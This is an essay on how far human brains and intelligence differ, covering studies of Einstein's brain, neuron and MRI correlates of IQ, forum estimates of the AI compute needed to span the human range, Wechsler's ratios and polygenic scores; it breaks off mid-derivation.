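Yudkowsky's claim that very different people have similar brains holds up well for overall size. Someone with an IQ of 145 and someone with an IQ of 55 are six SDs apart. With a correlation of 0.25 between IQ and brain volume, their brains should differ on average by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 SDs, which is 166 cubic centimetres, or 14 per cent of the average brain. Many pairs of people with the same IQ differ by more than this. The estimate assumes that the relationship stays the same at the extremes, where disorders that shrink the brain may alter it.

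Differences in neuron count are harder to call small. Walløe and colleagues give 2.8 billion neocortical neurons for the rhesus monkey and an average of about 21 billion for the Danes. The average Dane therefore has 7.5 times as many as the monkey, which makes the ratio of 2.2 between the Danes with the most and the fewest look modest. But those two Danes also differed by 17 billion neurons, almost as many as the 18 billion that separate the average Dane from the monkey. Alexander faced the same choice between ratios and differences when he compared brain sizes across species, and neuron counts don't resolve it.

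It is also not possible to tell how intelligent a person or animal is from a neuron count. The same laboratory found 15 billion neocortical neurons in the harbour porpoise, slightly more than in the Dane with the fewest. So the twofold spread in neurons does not by itself imply a twofold spread in intelligence.

The weak correlation between volume and IQ also leaves open how much neuron number matters, because volume is a poor guide to neuron number. In the men's frontal lobes, neuron density and neocortex volume each had an SD of 18 per cent of the average. Someone with a small but dense neocortex could therefore have more neurons than someone with a large one, and neuron number might predict intelligence better than volume does. *Aging and the human neocortex*, from the same line of research, says the functional importance of the differences in neuron number between ages and sexes is unknown.

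Only a weaker form of step 2 holds. People's brains differ moderately in size and perhaps twofold in neuron number, and differences in size probably have some effect on intelligence. But more than 90 per cent of the variance in IQ must come from something other than volume, such as neuron number, the shape and wiring of the cells, or what people have learned.

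## Einstein's brain and the search for differences in cells and wiring

Several researchers have looked in the brain of Einstein himself for physical differences finer than volume.

### How the brain survived

Einstein died at Princeton Hospital in April 1955, aged 76. Within seven hours the pathologist, Thomas Harvey, had removed his brain, weighed it and begun preserving it in formalin. He later photographed it, cut it into about 240 blocks and prepared microscope slides from them.

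Accounts differ on whether Einstein would have approved. Hughes (2014), in *The tragic story of how Einstein's brain was stolen*, writes that Einstein had left instructions against any study of his brain. But Witelson, Kigar and Harvey (1999), in *The exceptional brain of Albert Einstein*, quote a biography saying that he "insisted that his brain should be used for research". Harvey was the pathologist who removed the brain. According to Inverse, Einstein's son learned of the removal from a newspaper the next day, and Harvey then persuaded him to agree.

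Harvey took the brain with him when he moved to the Midwest. A reporter eventually found it in Wichita, Kansas, in two jars inside a box marked "Costa Cider", according to the University of Washington's *Einstein's Brain*. *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein* (Falk, Lepore and Noe, 2013) reports that Harvey gave tissue or photographs to at least 18 investigators. One of them tried to sequence DNA from a block of tissue in 1988, but the DNA had broken into fragments.

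### An ordinary weight and some unusual folds

Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams. Witelson's team compared it with the brains of 35 men of normal health, whose IQs averaged 116 and whose brains averaged 1,400 grams, with an SD of 118 grams. Einstein's brain was about 1.4 SDs below that average, though part of the gap reflects his age, since the brains of men in their seventies average about 1,340 grams. The paper also mentions two celebrated novelists, Ivan Turgenev, whose brain weighed 2,012 grams, and Anatole France, whose brain weighed 1,017 grams. Einstein's case is enough to show that exceptional work doesn't require a heavy brain, but a single case can't establish that some feature of a brain causes exceptional ability.

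In 1985, Marian Diamond and colleagues published an early attempt to find such a feature. They counted neurons and glial cells, which support and nourish neurons, in four areas of Einstein's cortex and in the same areas of 11 other men. In one area of the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, Einstein had fewer neurons per glial cell. In a passage quoted in the DNA Learning Center's *Einstein's Brain*, Diamond's team suggested that this might reflect heavier use of the tissue. If so, the extra glial cells would be a result of Einstein's thinking, not its cause.

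Witelson's team also focused on the parietal lobes, which support spatial and mathematical thinking, because Einstein had described his own thought as a play of images without words. Most measurements of his brain were less than two standard deviations from the average of the 35 men, so the team did not count them as different. But each half of his brain was 7.5 centimetres wide, compared with an average of 6.5, and he seemed to lack the parietal operculum, a fold that normally lies between two grooves. The two grooves appeared to run together in his brain, but not in any of the 182 hemispheres of the 35 men and 56 women in the collection. The researchers inferred that his parietal lobes had expanded early in life, leaving an unusually large region undivided by any major groove, and that the parts of this region might therefore be better connected.

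The 15 per cent extra width that the paper reports is less remarkable than it might sound. The standard deviation among the comparison men was half a centimetre, so Einstein's extra centimetre put him exactly two standard deviations above their average. If widths follow a bell curve, about one man in 44 would have a hemisphere at least that wide.

The fold may not have been missing. In 2010 Harvey's estate gave a museum a large collection of his photographs, and Falk's team studied 14 of them, most taken from unconventional angles. The team concluded that the two grooves are separate, that both opercula are present and that the brain isn't unusually round. It also found the parietal lobes grossly asymmetrical, whereas Witelson's team had found them unusually symmetrical.

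Falk and her colleagues found more unusual features by comparing the photographs with published descriptions of 85 other brains. Einstein's right frontal lobe has four ridges where most people have three. A groove in front of the motor cortex, the strip that controls movement, runs unbroken on both sides. It was unbroken in none of the 48 hemispheres scored in one atlas and in only two of 60 in another. His right motor cortex has a large knob in the area for the left hand. Some long-time violinists have one too, and Einstein played the violin. Falk and colleagues later defended this link against a critic by citing brain scans of musicians. If they are right, practice changed the shape of Einstein's brain, and decades of physics might have changed other parts of it.

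### One brain and many measurements

The psychologist Terence Hines reviewed this work in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014) and concluded that none of the studies support the claim that the brain's structure reflects Einstein's abilities. Neuroskeptic quotes his reasons at length in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?* (2014).

One reason is that Diamond's team made many comparisons. By Hines's count, they examined seven quantities in each of four areas, 28 comparisons in all, and reported one difference at the usual threshold. A comparison with no real difference passes that threshold by chance one time in 20. If all 28 comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the probability of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76 per cent. The true probability is somewhat lower, because several of the quantities were ratios of the others, but one positive result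 is still about what chance would produce.

The descriptions of folds have the same weakness. Falk's team list several patterns that occur in only 4 per cent of hemispheres, but anyone who checks 100 features of an ordinary brain should expect to find about four such patterns.

Hines also objects to explanations that researchers devise after seeing the anatomy. Falk's team connected an enlarged area for the face and tongue with Einstein's remark that his thinking was partly "muscular". Hines doubts that anyone who read the remark first would have predicted a large tongue area. This criticism applies less to Witelson's team, who had a reason to examine the parietal lobes before they measured them. But they supported their conclusion with old reports of large parietal lobes in the mathematician Gauss and the physicist Siljeström, even though they had criticised the same early literature for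 lacking normal brains for comparison.

His remaining complaint is about bias. He told Discover's *Probing Einstein's Brain for Clues to His Genius* that anyone who already knows a brain belonged to somebody very clever will find something to confirm it. He proposes giving experts unlabelled slides and asking them to pick out Einstein's. The test would be fair only if the other slides came from men of the same age and had been prepared in the same way in the 1950s, since otherwise the experts might just recognise old slides. Even if they picked correctly, that would not show that the difference had anything to do with Einstein's ability in physics. Frederick Lepore, one of Falk's co-authors, conceded to Discover that there is no way to prove that the parietal lobes gave Einstein his ability to picture curved space-time.

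### Neurons from living patients

Larger samples can show whether a feature goes with ability in general. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, obtained brain tissue from 46 people having surgery for epilepsy or tumours. To reach the diseased part, surgeons had to remove a piece of healthy-looking cortex from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The researchers kept slices of this tissue alive and recorded from its pyramidal neurons, the main type of neuron in the cortex. They also filled cells with a dye to trace the dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals. The patients had taken a full IQ test shortly before surgery, and the people measuring the cells didn't know the scores.

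In 25 patients, IQ correlated with total dendrite length per neuron at 0.51 and with the number of branches at 0.46. A neuron signals with brief spikes in voltage, which rise more slowly when it fires repeatedly. The speed of this rise at 20 to 40 spikes a second also correlated with IQ, at 0.46. At that rate, spikes in neurons from patients with IQs above 100 kept 84 per cent of their initial speed, compared with 74 per cent for patients with lower IQs.

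The researchers think the two findings are related, since larger neurons slowed down less. They also built computer models of the cells they had traced. The models with longer dendrites could time their spikes to inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while those with shorter dendrites could do so only up to about 200. A network of cells that follow faster signals could pass on more information, and a slight advantage in each of billions of neurons might add up to a large one.

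These correlations are much stronger than the one for brain volume, but the samples are small. With 25 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. Willerman's early correlation for brain volume was just as high, and larger studies found about half that. The researchers traced no more than two neurons in half of the patients. Epilepsy might also stunt neurons and lower IQ at the same time. The researchers found no sign that the cell measurements varied with the length or severity of the illness, but they could easily have missed such an effect in a sample this small. The patients' IQs ranged from 62 to 125 and averaged about 90, so the results are weak evidence about people at Einstein's end of the range.

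### Scans that point the other way

Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, studied healthy young adults with a type of MRI that tracks how water moves in the brain. Dendrites restrict this movement, as do axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron. A mathematical model uses the pattern of restriction to estimate how densely fibres fill the tissue and how much their directions vary. The team scanned 259 people in Germany, then repeated the analysis on 498 from the Human Connectome Project. Both groups took pattern-completion tests.

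People with higher scores had slightly less dense fibres that fanned out less.

| Measure | People | Correlation with score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrite length (Goriounova and colleagues) | 25 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Spike speed in rapid firing (Goriounova and colleagues) | 31 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Fibre density (Genç and colleagues), German sample | 259 | −0.13 | 2% |
| Fibre density, American sample | 498 | −0.10 | 1% |
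| Fanning out (Genç and colleagues), German sample | 259 | −0.21 | 4% |
| Fanning out, American sample | 498 | −0.15 | 2% |

Genç's team concluded that more intelligent people have smaller dendrites with fewer branches, the opposite of what Goriounova's team saw under the microscope. Genç's team points out that the maturing brain removes about half of its connections, and argues that a sparse network wastes less energy and separates signals from noise more easily.

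Goriounova's team suggest that the results can be reconciled because density is the amount of fibre in a given volume, and large neurons stand further apart than small ones. If one person's neurons each had 20 per cent more dendrite than another's but took up 40 per cent more space, the density would be 14 per cent lower (1.2 / 1.4 = 0.86), even though every neuron was bigger.

This reconciliation works for density but not obviously for the fanning out of fibres, which had the stronger correlation in both scan samples. Neurons with more branches should, if anything, have fibres pointing in more directions. However, Genç's team did not observe dendrites directly. Their signal combines dendrites with axons and averages over a vast number of cells, so their picture of smaller, simpler neurons is an interpretation. When they accounted for brain volume and the other measures, the fanning out no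 longer predicted scores independently in the American sample, though density did. The two teams also studied different people and different amounts of cortex. Someone could test the reconciliation directly by scanning surgical patients with the same method before the operation and then tracing the neurons that the surgeons remove.

### Connections across the whole brain

Other researchers predict intelligence from the pattern of connections between brain regions. In one method, people lie in a scanner with no task to do while it records changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity. Two regions count as connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a study of 884 young adults in which these patterns predicted 20 per cent of the variance in intelligence, about three times as much as brain volume does. Another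 study, of 296 young adults, predicted 40 per cent from networks that link regions with similar anatomy. According to the review, both results need replicating.

The higher figure calls for caution because it comes from the smaller sample. A brain divided into 360 regions, as in Genç's analysis, has 64,620 possible pairs of regions. With so many pairs, a statistical model can fit patterns that exist only by chance in the people it was built on. Patterns of activity may also partly reflect what people have learned, how alert they are and what they think about in the scanner, rather than only differences in hardware.

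### Why an exceptional brain could look ordinary

Researchers have also measured Einstein's brain in much finer detail than the parts Yudkowsky lists, without convincingly distinguishing it from other brains. But most of the properties that seem promising in larger samples were impossible to measure in his preserved brain. Recording spikes requires living cells, and recording patterns of activity requires a living person. Harvey also embedded the blocks of tissue in celloidin, a hard material that makes the stains that best reveal dendrites difficult or impossible to use.

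Even complete measurements might not have revealed much. Suppose that ten independent properties of the brain each correlate with IQ at 0.3 and together explain 90 per cent of the variance. Someone with an IQ of 160, four SDs above the mean, would on average be only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 SDs above the mean on each property. A researcher who checked the properties one at a time, using Witelson's threshold of two SDs, would class about four in five of them as normal.

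None of this is evidence that Einstein had such a brain, and his training and interests may account for much of what he achieved. If he did have one, Yudkowsky would be right that it differed from other brains only by "engine tweaks", each within the ordinary range. But ten tweaks in the same direction could still make a substantial difference to what a person can do.

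## A worked estimate that human ability spans a sixfold range of effective neurons

If exceptional ability comes from many small advantages in the brain, it might be possible to express their total in a single unit. tickybob (2025), a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, tries this with neurons in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) tickybob asks how many neurons a genius would need if people differed in intelligence only because of neuron number. That hypothetical count is the person's number of *effective neurons*. It could also serve as the unit for Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, which has none.

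### From a 17 per cent spread to a sixfold range

The estimate takes five steps.

1. The number of neurons in the cortex has an SD of 10 to 17 per cent of the average, depending on the source. tickybob uses 17.
2. Brain volume explains 5 to 15 per cent of the variance in test scores. tickybob uses 5 and lets volume stand in for neuron number. That share corresponds to a correlation of √0.05 = 0.224, so one extra SD of neurons goes with 0.224 SDs of intelligence.
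3. Gaining a full SD of intelligence from neurons alone would therefore take 1 / 0.224 = 4.47 SDs of neurons, and 4.47 × 17 per cent = 76 per cent. This is the SD of effective neurons.
4. In a population of 10 billion, the most intelligent person should be about 6.5 SDs above the average, which would be an IQ of nearly 198.
5. That person has 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the median number of effective neurons.

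The sixfold range is in effective neurons. The calculation converts every other advantage, such as better wiring or better schooling, into the number of extra neurons that would give the same benefit. Actual neuron counts vary much less. The person with the most neurons in Pakkenberg and Gundersen's Danish sample had only about one and a half times the average.

To apply this estimate to AI, tickybob treats neurons as the parameters of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Parameters are the adjustable strengths of a network's connections. To get the best results from a given amount of computing, developers increase the training data in proportion to the parameters, and the computing needed grows roughly with the product of the two. Six times the parameters therefore takes 6 × 6 = 36 times the computing, slightly less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's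 language models. From this, tickybob infers that on current trends AI would go from human level to superintelligence in a few years at most.

tickybob calls this a "toy model", says it is easy to poke holes in, and thinks the assumption that brains scale like transformers is "probably wrong". One reason to agree is that a person with six times as many neurons would not live through six times as much experience. A commenter, Raphael Roche, pointed out that a language model may have as many neurons before training as after it, while its abilities go from nothing to very high. He expected most of the differences between people to lie in their connections too. The post had originally asked how wide human-level intelligence is, and tickybob changed the title to the narrower question about computing at his suggestion.

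### Other inputs and an impossible result

The estimate depends on the share of variance chosen in step 2, although tickybob says the conclusions aren't sensitive to it. With an SD of 10 per cent and 15 per cent of the variance explained, the correlation is √0.15 = 0.387, the SD of effective neurons is 10 / 0.387 = 26 per cent, and the top person has 1 + 0.26 × 6.5 = 2.7 times the median. By the squaring rule, that is about 7 times the computing instead of 36. The choice of 5 per cent is at least fair, because it widens the range and so works against the claim that the range is narrow.

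The model has a worse problem below the average. If one SD is 76 per cent of the median, someone 1 / 0.76 = 1.3 SDs below the median, with an IQ of 80, has no effective neurons. About 9 people in 100 score lower, and the model implies a negative number of neurons for them, although most of them hold conversations and look after themselves. The post doesn't show this problem because tickybob measures only from the median up to the genius. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the village idiot and Einstein, and the model gives no usable neuron count for the village idiot.

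The problem comes from adding the same number of neurons for each SD. Suppose instead that each SD multiplies the number by the same factor. A spread of 17 per cent is about 0.17 on a natural-log scale, and 0.17 × 4.47 is again 0.76. One SD then multiplies effective neurons by e^0.76 = 2.1, and 6.5 SDs multiply them by e^(0.76 × 6.5) = e^4.94, or about 140. Nobody's count falls to zero, and the person with an IQ of 80 has a little over a third of the median.

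| SD of neuron count | Variance explained | SD of effective neurons | Top person, if each SD adds | Top person, if each SD multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 26% | 2.7 × median | 5.4 × median |
| 17% | 15% | 44% | 3.9 × median | 17 × median |
| 10% | 5% | 45% | 3.9 × median | 18 × median |
| 17% | 5% | 76% | 5.9 × median | 140 × median |

The choice of scale matters more than either measured input. On the multiplying scale, tickybob's own figures put the genius about 20,000 times (140²) above the median in computing, which would be a very wide human range.

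### Factors that add and factors that multiply

Another commenter, niplav, described two models of intelligence that correspond to these scales. In the first, intelligence is a sum of factors such as brain volume, the number of connections per neuron and the insulation of nerve fibres, so strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. In the second, the factors depend on each other and intelligence is their product. If any factor is close to zero, the brain can't think reliably however good the rest are.

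In a model where ability depends on ten factors, each set to 1 for the average person, someone who is 10 per cent better on all ten is 10 per cent better overall if the factors add, but 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as good if they multiply. Someone who is average on nine factors and has zero on the tenth has a tenth less ability than average if the factors add, and none if they multiply.

Adding many small independent factors produces a bell curve, while multiplying them produces a log-normal distribution, whose long right tail puts the best people much further from the median than the worst. The two are hard to tell apart when the spread is small. Adult height has an SD of about 4 per cent, so a man three SDs above average is 12 per cent taller than average under the bell curve and 13 per cent taller under the log-normal. With an SD of 76 per cent, the two models differ by a factor of more than 20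 at the top.

Test scores don't settle which of them is right. tickybob argued that IQs are close to a bell curve, which favours adding, but niplav and a third commenter, Mo Putera, replied that test publishers produce that shape themselves. They do it by converting ranks to scores, and the same conversion would turn even wealth into a bell curve. Raw scores don't help either, because the number of right answers depends on how many hard and easy questions the testers included.

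tickybob also appealed to genetics, where the effects of many variants on IQ seem to add up. niplav's hunch was that IQ may behave like the logarithm of some underlying ability, in which case effects that add on the IQ scale would multiply on the original one. niplav suggested looking at how people's results spread out on practical tasks, such as the machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench, a test built to compare AI systems with human experts. Even then someone would have to choose a measure of success, and niplav was open to the possibility that intelligence has no natural scale.

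### Whether neurons cause the whole correlation

Step 3 also assumes that the entire correlation between brain size and IQ arises because extra neurons make people more intelligent. If part of the correlation has another cause, each extra neuron adds less intelligence, so the genius needs more of them. Replacing 0.224 with the within-family correlation of 0.18 from the large sibling study raises the estimate of the top person's effective neurons from 5.9 to 7.1 times the median.

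The estimated range could just as well be too wide, because the estimate takes its spread from neuron counts but its correlation from brain volume. If neuron number predicts IQ better than volume does, the range is narrower. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Alexander calls this the "obvious next step" in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, and knows of no one who has taken it. Using volume for both figures, with the UK Biobank SD of 9.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.25, puts the top person at 1 + (0.095 / 0.25) × 6.5 = 3.5 times the median on the adding scale.

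Ryan Greenblatt uses the same correlation in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He assumes that one SD of brain size is 12 per cent and adds 0.3 SDs of IQ. About twenty increases of 12 per cent make a factor of ten, so a brain ten times as large should gain 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. If the training data must grow along with the brain, the gain per tenfold increase in computation falls to 3 SDs. At those rates, tickybob's 6.5 SDs would take between 12 and 150 times as much computation. Greenblatt warns that ageing and harmful mutations may shrink brains and lower IQ separately, which would make the gain from size look larger than it is.

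He gives more weight to results from actual AI systems. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by roughly one human SD on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. At one SD for each factor of ten, 6.5 SDs would take about 3 million times the computing, rather than 36 times. The exam figures are rough and based on people who chose to sit those exams, not on the whole population. Still, the gap between 36 and 3 million makes it hard to use the correlation in human brains to forecast development effort.

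### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is now on the most widely used IQ tests, made a much older attempt to measure the human range without using neurons or the brain's wiring. He collected about ninety sets of measurements for his book *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). For each set, he imagined 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest and divided the 999th person's result by the 2nd person's, leaving out the lowest and highest results as possible errors. William Stephenson's 1936 review of the book lists some of the ratios.

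| Measurement | Ratio of 999th to 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Most of the ratios for abilities are between two and three, and Wechsler concluded that people differ less than everyone supposes. He had earlier proposed that the largest ratio was the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718. Stephenson treated this proposal as a search for perfection.

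Some of these ratios mean very little, such as the one for IQ, which has no true zero. When Wechsler's data were collected, testers usually calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age. A modern test would give nearly the same ratio, but only because its makers set the average at 100 and the SD at 15. The 2nd and 999th people are about 2.9 SDs either side of the average, so their IQs are about 57 and 143, and 143 / 57 = 2.5. If the makers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the SD at 15, the ratio would be 1.09. The ratio for body temperature would also fall, to below 1.01, if it were measured in kelvin, which count from absolute zero.

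Stephenson accepted the ratios for the body but expected much larger ones for the mind. He cited an intelligence test that about 400 students a year took for entrance to University College London, on which the 2nd and 999th people would score 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A sample of the whole population would vary even more than these university applicants. A tester could also raise the ratio at will by giving people more questions and more time, since the able would keep answering while the weakest still got almost nothing right. He thought the ratio could reach the hundreds.

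That objection doesn't apply to card sorting, where people do a fixed job and the time they take has a true zero. A ratio of 2.5 there is evidence that people differ only modestly at simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about physics. Wechsler himself thought people are much alike in capacity but rejected the inference that they differ little in achievement. Stephenson reports that he held that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in what they produce.

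His word "capacity" can also mislead. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, from the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, notes that Wechsler used it to mean what people can do now, not the most they could ever do. The ratios therefore include the effects of practice and schooling, and can't isolate the brain's contribution.

### The brain's energy limits

There is also an argument from physics. If the brain already computes almost as efficiently as physically possible, then no one's brain can do vastly more computing than anyone else's on a similar supply of energy. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* contains the best-known calculation supporting the claim that the brain is this efficient, though Cannell is writing about how far AI can improve on the brain.

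He starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. He argues that reliable signals need more energy, up to about fifty times that minimum. He then estimates that sending signals along the brain's fibres must use between 0.1 and 1 watt, and that operations at its synapses, the junctions between neurons, must use about the same amount. The brain runs on around 10 watts, so he places it within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

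*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes nearly every step. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. Cannell's figure for multiplying two numbers at a synapse is about 6,000 electronvolts of energy, while a digital device could in principle do the same multiplication with less than 0.32. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like the brain, lose the energy of each signal as heat, and he agreed that he should say so more carefully.

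Cannell's narrower claim may well be right, but it does little to limit the differences between people. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which is large enough to contain tickybob's 5.9-fold range. A limit on the best possible brain also doesn't stop other brains from falling far below it. And Cannell explicitly leaves out how well the brain's learned methods suit its tasks, so two people whose brains perform the same number of operations a second on the same 10 watts could still differ widely in what those operations achieve.

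## Polygenic scores and how thousands of small genetic differences add up

Geneticists can also add up small advantages by counting the favourable variants a person carries, and can ask what would happen if someone carried far more. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014), a set of lecture notes by the physicist Stephen Hsu, estimates that two people differ at about one in a thousand of the 3 billion letters in the human genome, or a few million places. By the same crude count, a human and a chimp differ at about one place in a hundred.

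### How an association study works

Researchers used to pick a gene that seemed likely to matter for the brain and compare the test scores of people with different versions of it. The samples were too small, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports only one qualified success. A version of the APOE gene is associated with slightly lower ability in old age and accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

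In genome-wide association studies, like the one on brain volume, researchers test millions of variable places in the genome instead of guessing which genes matter. At a typical place, some chromosomes carry one letter and the rest carry another, so each person has zero, one or two copies of a given version. For each place, researchers plot the trait against the number of copies and fit a straight line, whose slope is the estimated effect of one copy. They adjust for things like age, sex and ancestry.

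A million independent tests at the usual threshold of 1 in 20 would give about 50,000 false positives by chance alone. Geneticists therefore accept a variant only if chance would produce such a strong correlation less than once in 20 million tests. Even then, they have usually found only the region of the genome that contains the cause, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

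In 2018 Savage and colleagues applied this method to the intelligence scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome that correlate with the scores. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports a still larger study. Nearly three quarters of Savage's sample came from UK Biobank, according to *Dynamics of cognitive variability with age and its genetic underpinning*. Those participants took only a short reasoning test, on a touchscreen or online. Scores from two sittings of that test correlate at about 0.6, so a good deal of the variation in scores is noise.

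Many UK Biobank volunteers never took the test. Van den Berg and colleagues estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them, which brought the sample to 455,402 people and the number of variants to 550. Adding a separate set of studies raised the totals to 490,700 people and 620 variants. The estimates are rough. When the team hid some volunteers' real scores and estimated them the same way, the real and estimated scores correlated at 0.46. The team thinks the estimates probably also reflect some influences other than intelligence, such as social position.

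Years of education are easier to study, because almost every health survey asks about them. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 3,037,499 people and found 3,952 variants associated with years of education. One copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and 90 per cent of the effects are between 0.9 and 3.5 weeks. The strongest variants each explain about 0.04 per cent of the variance.

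### From single variants to a score

A polygenic score adds these effects together. If *x* is the number of copies a person has of each variant and *w* is the estimated effect of one copy, then

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Someone with two copies of a variant worth 1.4 weeks and one copy of a variant worth 0.9 gets 2 × 1.4 + 0.9 = 3.7 weeks from those two variants. Software reduces the weights of neighbouring variants, since adding both in full would count the same effect twice. Researchers then test the score on people outside the original study, because it can fit chance patterns in the people used to build it.

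Variants that miss the strict threshold also improve prediction, since many of them have real effects too small to prove one at a time. In one American sample, Okbay and colleagues explained 9.1 per cent of the variance in schooling with the proven variants alone and 15.8 per cent with a much larger set. In that sample, 71 per cent of people in the top tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 7 per cent in the bottom tenth. But the score predicts any one person's schooling poorly, because the SD of schooling among people with the same score is still about √(1 − 0.158) = 92 per cent of the SD in the whole sample.

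Polygenic scores for intelligence are less predictive. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports a test on British twins of a score based on Savage's data, with those twins removed. The score explained 4 per cent of the variance in general ability in childhood, 6 per cent in adolescence and 8 per cent at about age 25. The best published figure for cognitive abilities is 11 per cent.

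### Comparing siblings

Some of this predictive power comes from the families that people grow up in. Parents with variants that favour schooling may have more education and money, and so give their children a better start in addition to passing on the variants. As with brain volume, comparing siblings removes much of this family influence.

The twin study compared fraternal twins, who are as genetically different as ordinary siblings. Okbay and colleagues combined data on siblings with data on people whose parents had also given DNA, and accounted for the parents' scores.

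| Trait | Source | Effect within families, as a share of the effect among unrelated people |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | Okbay and colleagues | 56% |
| Cognitive performance | Okbay and colleagues | 82% |
| Height | Okbay and colleagues | 91% |
| General ability, young adults | *Polygenic score prediction* | 51% |
| Height, young adults | *Polygenic score prediction* | 87% |

The drop for education is larger when measured by variance explained, since only 31 per cent (0.556²) of the score's predictive power comes from a person's own variants. The two studies give different results for cognitive ability, and the second included so few twins that its adult figure is imprecise.

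*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* argues against calling the family part "bias", since it helps predict which children will have trouble with reading. That is fair if the aim is prediction, but estimating how a different set of variants would change a person's ability requires the within-family figure. Even that figure can include effects of the environment. If teachers gave more attention to tall children, variants for height would raise test scores, and the taller sibling would do better.

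### The gap between twins and DNA

Twin studies suggest that genes matter far more than polygenic scores do. Identical twins share all their variants and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between their correlations gives an estimate of heritability:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

Hsu reproduces correlations for general ability from six groups of twins. In the British group, the correlation is 0.67 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 48 per cent. Estimates for the six groups range from 42 to 70 per cent, and van den Berg and colleagues cite figures of 60 to 80 per cent from twin and sibling studies.

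Geneticists can also estimate how much of the variation in test scores all common variants would explain together if they knew each variant's effect exactly. One way is to check whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar test scores. For the UK Biobank test, van den Berg and colleagues get 16 to 23 per cent, depending on how they combine the test scores. Larger samples should bring polygenic scores closer to that level but not beyond it. The gap between that level and the twin estimate is called the "missing heritability".

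Part of it comes from the poor test, because noise in a score counts as a non-genetic difference and lowers the heritability. If 60 per cent of the variance in a single sitting of the UK Biobank test is stable, a heritability of 23 per cent becomes 0.23 / 0.6 = 38 per cent for the stable part.

Rare variants, which most association studies miss, may also explain some of the missing heritability. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people. On average across 34 traits and diseases, they found that DNA accounts for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives, with rare variants contributing 20 of those 88 percentage points.

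People on both sides of the debate say this result solves the problem, but they disagree about what it shows, as Alexander describes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. The estimates from relatives may be lower than those from twins. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the blog The Infinitesimal, compares three methods that use DNA in different ways, and all three put the average heritability across traits at around 30 per cent. On that view, much of what twin studies attribute to genes is not genetic in the simple additive sense.

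The gap between heritability estimates from whole genomes and from twins varies a great deal between traits. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* gives 70 per cent from genomes and 80 per cent from twins for height, but 30 and 70 per cent for body mass index, and suggests that interactions between genes may explain the second gap. According to *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, rare variants probably can't explain the remaining gap, because selection against most variants that affect the brain is too weak to keep them rare. Twin studies can also underestimate heritability. Couples tend to resemble each other in ability, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* points out that twin studies wrongly attribute the resulting similarity to the home.

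The true heritability of intelligence could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The distance between the average and the best combination of genes scales with the square root of heritability, so this fourfold uncertainty leads to only a twofold uncertainty in the distance.

### How far the best genotype lies above the average

Suppose that intelligence depends on *N* variable places in the genome. Each place has two equally common versions, one favourable and one unfavourable. People inherit each copy independently, and every favourable copy adds the same amount to intelligence. Each person then has 2*N* copies, each with a 50% chance of being favourable.

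1. The average person has *N* favourable copies.
2. Each toss has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the variance of the total is 2*N* × 0.25 = *N*/2, and the SD is √(*N*/2) copies.
3. The best possible genotype has all 2*N* favourable copies, which is *N* more than the average.
4. In SDs, that distance is *N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*).

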